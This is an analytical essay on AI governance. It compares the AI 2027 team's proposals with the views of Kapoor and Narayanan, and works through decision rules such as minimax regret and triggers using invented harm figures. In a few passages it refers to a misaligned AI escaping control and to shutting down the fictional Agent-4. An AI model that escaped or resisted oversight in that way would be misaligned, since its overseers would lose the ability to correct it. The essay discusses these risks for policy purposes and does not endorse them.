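Kapoor and Narayanan had asked advocates of restriction to say exactly what they wanted. Plan A does so, and many of its proposals are ones that Kapoor and Narayanan had feared.

| Policy | Kapoor and Narayanan | The AI 2027 team, in Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | Export controls are a modest measure, but do little to keep dangerous abilities from spreading | The United States and China jointly control who gets advanced chips |
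| Licensing | Opposed, since it gives governments lasting power over what companies release | Licensed data centres, with a shared ceiling on capabilities |
| Open-weight models | Opposed to restrictions | Companies publish their methods, but leading models stay in guarded data centres |

The disagreement about chips is partly factual. Kapoor and Narayanan say AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, while Alexander thinks the chip supply would be easy to control. Both could be right at different times, because a company needs a huge number of chips to build the most advanced model first, but a rival that copies it later may need far fewer. Chip controls are therefore more useful for delaying the first superintelligence than for keeping criminals from getting hacking abilities that the most advanced models had a year earlier.

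Today's export controls belong to Plan B, where they are the mildest way of slowing China against its will. Plan A would replace them with controls that China helps to run. But if China would accept that deal because it is losing, today's controls may help make the deal possible.

The ceiling on capabilities would be extraordinary by Kapoor and Narayanan's definition, because it would address harm that has not yet happened and restrict companies that may never cause any. A legislature could approve it through ordinary lawmaking, but Kapoor and Narayanan would probably still see it as the permanent expansion of government power they warn about.

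The two teams disagree less about openness than their reputations suggest. Both fear that a few companies will hold most of the power, and Plan A would force those companies to publish their methods so that dozens of others could catch up. But Plan A would limit the guarded data centres' connections so severely that copying a leading model over the network would take decades. A single open-weight release would defeat that precaution. Kapoor and Narayanan could reply that open-weight models are already only months behind the leading ones, so the two governments would have to act before open-weight models became dangerous.

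### The companies propose limits on themselves

By the autumn, AI companies were proposing their own limits. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that a coordinated safety plan might be coming soon, as Oreskovic (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a way to measure where the limits should be.

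He recommended perplexity. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a text. Its loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that came next, and its perplexity is *e* to the power of its loss. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely words, so lower figures are better. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure but preferred it to computing power, because AI research has sped up largely by using computing power more efficiently.

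Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the broader proposal on 30 November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also says companies must keep building smarter AI. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, companies would agree on the limits and would need adequate safeguards before each increase in capability.

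Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to Pachocki's proposal on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Companies measure loss before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and reward to write code and solve problems, so it misses much of what makes a model capable. Loss is also easy to game, and a limit based on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. In AI 2027, OpenBrain improves Agent-3 by repeatedly training it on its own best answers, which a limit on pretraining loss alone would probably not have stopped.

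Anthropic would rather monitor AI research directly. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to report how much of the research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and check the figures. According to Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants legislation that sets a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

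Kapoor and Narayanan have less reason to object to these proposals than to the June directive, at least while the limits are voluntary. Narayanan had suggested self-improvement as a better target for regulation than computing power. For the AI 2027 team, limits that only American companies accept would amount to Plan C. Chinese companies would keep advancing, and Kokotajlo puts the American lead at about six months, so American companies could wait at a limit for roughly that long before they had to cross it or fall behind.

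## Choosing policy without knowing which account is right

Governments have to decide whether to restrict powerful AI before anyone can show whether *AI 2027* or "AI as Normal Technology" is closer to the truth. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay ends with principles for such decisions. They doubt that evidence will lead the experts to agree, because the two sides interpret it differently. Statisticians and policy analysts have studied this kind of problem for over seventy years, and their methods can help an official work out when a mixed policy is better than committing to one account.

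### Compromise, probabilities and legitimacy

Narayanan and Kapoor think compromise, the usual response to disagreement, is unlikely to work here. Some measures, such as transparency, reduce risk in either future and need no compromise. Others help in one future and do harm in the other. Containing a superintelligence would require people to unite against it and put AI under central control, while protecting people from terrorists, oppressive governments and exploitative companies would require spreading power out, which often means making powerful AI widely available. A compromise such as a licensing scheme full of exemptions might fail to contain a superintelligence and still keep small firms out of the market.

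An official might instead estimate how likely each future is and weigh each policy's benefits against its drawbacks. An outcome with a value of *U* and a 10% chance of happening would then count as 0.1 × *U*. Narayanan and Kapoor object to every number in this calculation. An insurer can work out the odds of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules of the game, but nobody can do either for an AI catastrophe. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgment, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Nobody can even be sure whether a given policy would make things better or worse. People also value outcomes differently, and someone who counts all the people who might ever live may consider extinction so bad that nothing else in the calculation matters.

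They also argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Requiring a licence limits freedom in this way, but spending public money on defences does not. In their experience, many scholars who opposed California's AI safety bill thought the government was exceeding its authority, because the case for the bill depended on premises those scholars did not share.

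Scott Alexander's rebuttal for the AI Futures Project argued that the essay applies these standards selectively. He pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor worry about AI eroding social trust, though nobody has a precise model of how that might happen. He also asked whether their concern about AI and discrimination would pass their own test for limits on freedom. He is right that the standards would rule out too much if officials applied them strictly. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument still matters in practice, because voters who think a restriction has no basis are likely to elect someone who will repeal it.

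Narayanan and Kapoor propose that officials choose policies using two principles instead of probabilities. Value pluralism means preferring policies that people with very different values can accept. Robustness means preferring policies that will help, or at least do no harm, even if their main assumptions turn out to be wrong.

### Resilience and the "no regret" label

These principles lead Narayanan and Kapoor to favor resilience. They borrow the concept from Marchant and Stevens, who compared it with three other ways of governing new technology: risk analysis, precaution and liability. Narayanan and Kapoor think risk analysis and precaution suit AI badly, because its risks are hard to identify before people use it. They consider liability better, but think courts may struggle to establish what caused a harm and the threat of lawsuits may discourage useful development. They sort the measures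 that build resilience into four groups.

| Group | Examples | Future in which it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening society in general | Protecting the free press and fair labour markets | Either |
| Building the capacity to respond | Research on risks, transparency rules, technical experts in government | Either |
| Warnings and defences | Early warning systems, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, incentives for defenders to adopt AI | Either |
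| Spreading out AI and control over it | Open models, more competition, several regulators instead of one | A normal one; it could make a superintelligence harder to control |

"AI as Normal Technology" calls every measure in the table "no regret" except those that spread AI, and control over it, more widely. It recommends that governments cautiously adopt those too, while getting better at changing course. Adopting these measures is not neutral between the two accounts, because it would do harm if the paper's account is wrong. Alexander took the advice to be that governments should do everything both sides want, then settle the remaining conflicts by not worrying too much about extinction. He would settle them keeping in mind that AI may be the greatest challenge humanity has ever faced.

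People also disagree about which measures officials would not regret, whichever account is right. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress published 23 recommendations meant to have benefits, or at least low costs, even if AI never automates its own research. They include tighter controls on AI chips and the machines that make them. But "AI as Normal Technology" classes export controls as nonproliferation, which it opposes. Officials are less likely to regret the policies in the two teams' joint statement, because people with opposite forecasts approved them.

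Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself. Researchers know very little, for example, about how criminals actually use AI. The AI Incident Database relies on news reports, so it records mainly what journalists choose to cover. Governments could pay for better data, and for studies that researchers with opposing views design together. They could also consider how much they would learn from a policy. They would not always learn more from policies that favour openness, because although outsiders can study open-weight models more easily, a company can more easily monitor how people use a model kept on its own servers.

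Another worry is that laws can fix categories too early. If a legislature classifies all insurance as "high-risk", the same rules may cover a system that decides claims and one that only reads scanned forms. If a law recognises only full automation and full human control, companies have little reason to develop supervision that falls in between. Narayanan and Kapoor do not conclude that governments should avoid regulation. They point out that a US law passed in 2000 helped online commerce grow by making electronic signatures valid.

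### Whether a risk can be too speculative

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, using the word in an unusual sense to mean that the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. The asteroid YR4 posed a risk of this kind. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was already either on course to hit or not, and further measurements settled the question. By contrast, if an analyst gives nuclear war a 10% chance over the next decade, further observation probably won't settle the matter, because the outcome depends on events that have yet to happen.

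Alexander accepts that AI catastrophe is harder to forecast than nuclear war, but he considers this a difference of degree, because forecasts of nuclear war are also uncertain. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. Two groups of skilled forecasters gave estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war that differed tenfold. A forecast could also change completely depending on unknown facts, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan soon.

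Alexander argues that ignoring speculative risks would be a mistake even if "speculative" were a meaningful category of risk. His example is COVID-19. On 3 March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the virus. "Growthers" saw cases rising exponentially and expected a pandemic. "Base-raters" thought the worst outcomes were unlikely because the world usually doesn't change very quickly. Cowen was not sure who was right, though he was becoming more worried. Alexander thinks people should have acted on their best guess at the time instead of waiting for proof.

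Alexander knew how this example had ended when he chose it, and he raises the objection himself by mentioning the public scare over Halley's Comet in 1910. He answers that he wants officials to use their best judgment and not treat great uncertainty as certainty of safety. This is sensible, but it doesn't tell a government how much to spend on a danger that may not exist. He may also have read too much into the essay. He admits that it never explicitly tells officials to neglect speculative risks, and it supports early warning systems and research into those risks.

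Whether the question can be answered at all probably matters less than whether the answer will come before the government has to decide. Astronomers could keep measuring the asteroid 2024 YR4 because it could not have hit anything for seven years. Officials in March 2020 did not have that time, because the coronavirus was spreading while they waited for better evidence. Misalignment would be like the virus if the first conclusive evidence came from a system that had already escaped control. In that case, the fact that research might eventually settle the question would be a poor reason to wait.

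Alexander makes a similar argument about dangers that are decades away. Americans now regret that earlier generations ran up debt, overused antibiotics and built too few homes. He accepts that distant problems are harder to prevent and therefore deserve less weight, so his argument supports cheap early steps better than expensive ones.

### Rules for deciding under uncertainty

The rule Narayanan and Kapoor reject is expected value. The statistician Leonard Savage gave it its best-known defence, which Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, set out in a revised edition of a book from 1954. A person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. If *p* is the probability of a fast takeoff, the expected harm of a policy is

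*p* × (harm in a fast future) + (1 − *p*) × (harm in a normal future).

Savage treated probability as a personal degree of belief, so he would not have minded that nobody can derive *p* from past catastrophes. But a government consists of many people with different beliefs, and his theory has no rule for choosing whose *p* to use.

An official can choose a policy without estimating any probabilities by comparing the worst case each policy could lead to and choosing the policy with the least harmful one. But the official may then give up a great deal to avoid something very unlikely.

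Savage (1951) proposed a less pessimistic alternative, minimax regret, in *The Theory of Statistical Decision*. Regret is the difference between the harm a policy does in a given future and the harm the best available policy would have done in that same future. An official finds the largest regret each policy could cause and chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest. This rule also needs no probabilities, but adding another policy to the list can change the answer.

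Robust decision making was designed for what Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, call deep uncertainty. Under deep uncertainty, analysts do not know, or the parties cannot agree on, how the world works, how likely the possibilities are or how to value the outcomes. "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" disagree about at least the first two.

Lempert and colleagues use a computer to generate hundreds to millions of scenarios. They look for a robust policy, one that everyone involved would judge to perform reasonably well compared with the alternatives in most of those scenarios. The computer then searches for futures in which the policy fails, and the analysts try to improve it. When they applied the method to economic growth and the environment over the 21st century, they found that no fixed policy, from staying the course to a crash effort, was robust.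 Robust policies are often adaptive, meaning they change as new information arrives.

An adaptive policy can loosen restrictions as well as tighten them. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) gives the example of a "safety valve" in climate policy, which ensures that emissions fall but keeps the cost from rising too high. A government could likewise decide in advance what evidence would lead it to lift a restriction on AI.

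### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a government can restrict powerful AI now, leave AI open, or adopt no-regret measures and agree in advance on triggers, which are observable events that bring in stronger policies. The table gives the harm from each option in a fast future like that of AI 2027 and in a normal one. The numbers are invented to show how the rules work.

| Policy | Harm in a fast future | Harm in a normal future | Regret in a fast future | Regret in a normal future |
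|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction | 40 | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| Openness | 90 | 10 | 50 | 0 |
| No-regret measures with triggers | 55 | 15 | 15 | 5 |

An official who looks only at the worst case would choose restriction, because its worst result is 40, compared with 55 for triggers and 90 for openness. An official using minimax regret would choose triggers, because their largest regret is 15, compared with 20 for restriction and 50 for openness.

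The expected harm is 30 + 10*p* for restriction, 10 + 80*p* for openness and 15 + 40*p* for triggers. Openness is therefore best if *p* is below 1/8, triggers between 1/8 and 1/2, and restriction above 1/2. An official does not need to know *p* exactly, since triggers are the best choice at both 15% and 45%.

If the triggers fire too late, the stronger policies take effect after most of the damage is done, and the harm in a fast future is 80 instead of 55.

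| Rule | Best policy if triggers fire in time | Best policy if triggers fire too late |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Restriction | Restriction |
| Minimax regret | Triggers | Restriction |
| Expected harm | Openness if *p* is below 1/8, triggers up to 1/2, restriction above | Openness if *p* is below 2/7, restriction above |

Late triggers are not the best choice at any value of *p*. Compared with openness, they increase harm by 5 in a normal future and reduce it by 10 in a fast one, so they are better than openness only if *p* is above 1/3. At those probabilities, restriction is better than both.

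The two sides would also find it harder to agree if the triggers didn't work. Suppose *p* is about 20% for Ege Erdil and above 50% for Kokotajlo, as in their November 2026 debate. Kokotajlo would choose restriction whether or not the triggers work. Erdil would choose triggers if they work and openness if they don't, and openness is the option furthest from restriction in this example.

Real triggers would probably work some of the time. If they have an even chance of firing in time, the average harm in a fast future is 67.5, and triggers have the lowest expected harm when *p* is between about 18% and 35%. Under minimax regret, again using the average harm in a fast future, triggers are better than restriction only if they fire in time more than four times in five. A mixed policy is therefore a good compromise only for a government that can detect the change and act on it quickly.

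### What a government can undo

A government that might change its mind should be wary of anything it can't reverse. The clearest case is the release of an open-weight model, which nobody can take back. If officials instead delay the release and later conclude that the model was safe, the company can still release it.

*The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, shows how this might go wrong even without a takeoff. In one scenario, AI progress has mostly levelled off when a company releases a powerful open-weight model in late 2027, with protections against misuse. Researchers break the protections within months, and hackers use the altered model to attack shops and local governments. Governments hurriedly ban the publication of very large models, but the altered model has already spread everywhere. If this scenario is plausible, the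 figure of 10 for openness in a normal future is too low.

Alexander says his team does not want to ban open models while leaving the big companies alone. He expects the companies' models to become dangerous long before open ones do. On that view, officials could focus on the companies first and leave most open models alone for now.

Licensing could be hard to reverse even though a legislature can repeal it, because the firms that hold licences would benefit from keeping competitors out and would have the money to lobby for that. Narayanan and Kapoor think a market with only a few models would also be fragile. They compare it to the 2000s, when computer worms spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. If most products depended on the same model, one flaw could affect them all. A law that expired unless legislators renewed it would make permanent licensing less likely, though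 supporters of licensing might find it too weak.

Delay also causes permanent harm. If restrictions hold up a medical discovery, some patients who would have lived will die. The AI 2027 team would answer that losing control of a superintelligence is worse and at least as permanent. An official therefore has to compare the permanent losses on both sides and cannot choose a policy simply by avoiding irreversible harm.

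Other measures mainly give a government more choices later. Hiring technical experts or collecting data on automated research does not commit it to restriction. Research into verification, meaning ways for rival countries to check how each other's AI chips are used, is particularly valuable because the technology takes time to develop. Fist and Khan report that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on it. They warn that without better technology, a government that wanted to slow only the most dangerous research might have no option except a complete pause.

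Openness now can also make later restrictions less effective. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to spread AI out and to be ready to change course. Alexander asked whether financial sanctions on terrorists would be easier to tighten with a few large banks or with thousands of cryptocurrencies. Similarly, a government can give orders to five AI companies much faster than to 5,000 organisations running copies of an open model. Anyone who recommends both openness and triggers for later restrictions has to explain what those restrictions could still achieve after the models have spread.

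### What triggers would need

The Institute for Progress has made one of the more detailed proposals for triggers. It wants the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to work with companies on thresholds for automated AI research. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power from that research to safety work, defences or new uses for existing AI. AI could still improve much faster than it does today. Narayanan and Kapoor might find this easier to accept than a general slowdown, because the company would put more resources into spreading AI's benefits.

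The proposal leaves the hardest decision for later. If a threshold were crossed, officials would only consider moving resources, and the institute does not ask anyone to commit to the guidelines in advance. It thinks the guidelines are mainly useful for getting government and industry to plan what they would do after a sudden leap in capabilities. This flexibility helps if the alarm is false, but if the leap were real, officials would still have to argue about what to do.

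A trigger also depends on information reaching officials quickly. If officials waited for one of the quarterly summaries that California and New York require, and then for a review as long as the eleven weeks METR spent at Anthropic, nearly six months could pass before they decided anything. In AI 2027, Agent-4 appears six months after Agent-3 automates coding. Continuous reporting, or evaluators who work permanently inside the companies, would cut much of officials' wait.

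Someone in government must then understand the information and have the legal power to act on it. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to give the center at least $84 million a year and a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official. Congress would also have to create any binding powers before they were needed. The US government can act quickly, as it did against Anthropic's new models in June 2026, but in that case officials did not cite a threshold agreed in advance.

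Officials may also disagree about how much time they have. In 2025 the research organisation RAND ran exercises in which participants advised the US government on its response to AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that participants' advice depended on how long they thought they had to act, which depended in turn on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its normal procedures. Agreeing on the definition of a threshold in advance would remove part of this disagreement in an emergency.

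How low to set the threshold depends on the decision rule. In the illustrative example, an official using minimax regret would abandon triggers if delays raised the harm in a fast future from 55 to above 60, but would tolerate false alarms until they doubled the harm in a normal future, from 15 to 30. That official therefore has a reason to set thresholds low. An official who minimizes expected harm and thinks a fast takeoff unlikely would worry more about false alarms and set thresholds higher.

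### Testing policies against written futures

Governments can look for these weaknesses before they adopt a policy. In the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI 2027 team asks anyone proposing a policy to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. The writer has to keep asking what happens next, and whether each person or country in the story is acting in its own interests. A plan to "beat China", for instance, has to include what America would do with its lead during the year before China catches up.

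The team found a gap in its plan this way. It wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder, but realised that much of the technology for verifying such an agreement did not exist. It added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology, and gave verification a higher priority in its advice for the present.

It also tested a law that would make AI companies liable for the harm they cause. In the AI 2027 scenario, the law does nothing to help OpenBrain decide whether to shut down Agent-4. That result depends partly on the scenario the team chose. Liability might work well against misuse or ordinary accidents, and the team accepts that a supporter of the law could write a different scenario and argue that it is more plausible. Scenario scrutiny can show which assumptions about the future a policy relies on, but not whether they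 are true.

A vivid story can also make one future seem more likely than it is. The team considers this perhaps the biggest danger of the method, and recommends policies that would work in many other plausible futures. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) similarly warns that people are more likely to stick to a bad initial estimate when they plan around a single scenario. An official who has read only AI 2027 or only "AI as Normal Technology" runs this risk.

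British officials can use the Government Office for Science's five scenarios, which leave out any action by the British government so that departments can add their own policies. The office advises departments to work out where a plan fails in each scenario and which changes would help in several of them. Departments should also decide what to measure to know which future is arriving, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*. They would need this information to set a trigger.

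The Centre for Future Generations used its own five scenarios, which range from a plateau to a takeoff, to choose between policies. For the Centre's *AI Preparedness*, evaluators rated more than forty options for Europe on urgency, political feasibility, difficulty and performance across the scenarios, and kept the twenty that did well in every scenario. These include hiring AI experts at close to industry pay, using AI to defend critical infrastructure from hackers, and researching how to make open models harder to misuse.

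Some of the options may be robust partly because they have little to do with AI. A single European capital market, for example, would help companies raise money in any of the five futures. The evaluators rated it very urgent but gave it a low score for political feasibility.

A more serious limitation is that the method tends to leave out the policies a trigger would bring in. The centre gave priority to robust, feasible options over those that suit only one scenario. That is a good way to decide what to do now, but the stronger policies reserved for a trigger will usually suit only one scenario. An emergency limit on automated research, for example, might be essential in a takeoff but wasteful in a plateau, so it would probably not make the list. Governments therefore need a second list, of measures to draft, fund and rehearse but not yet use.
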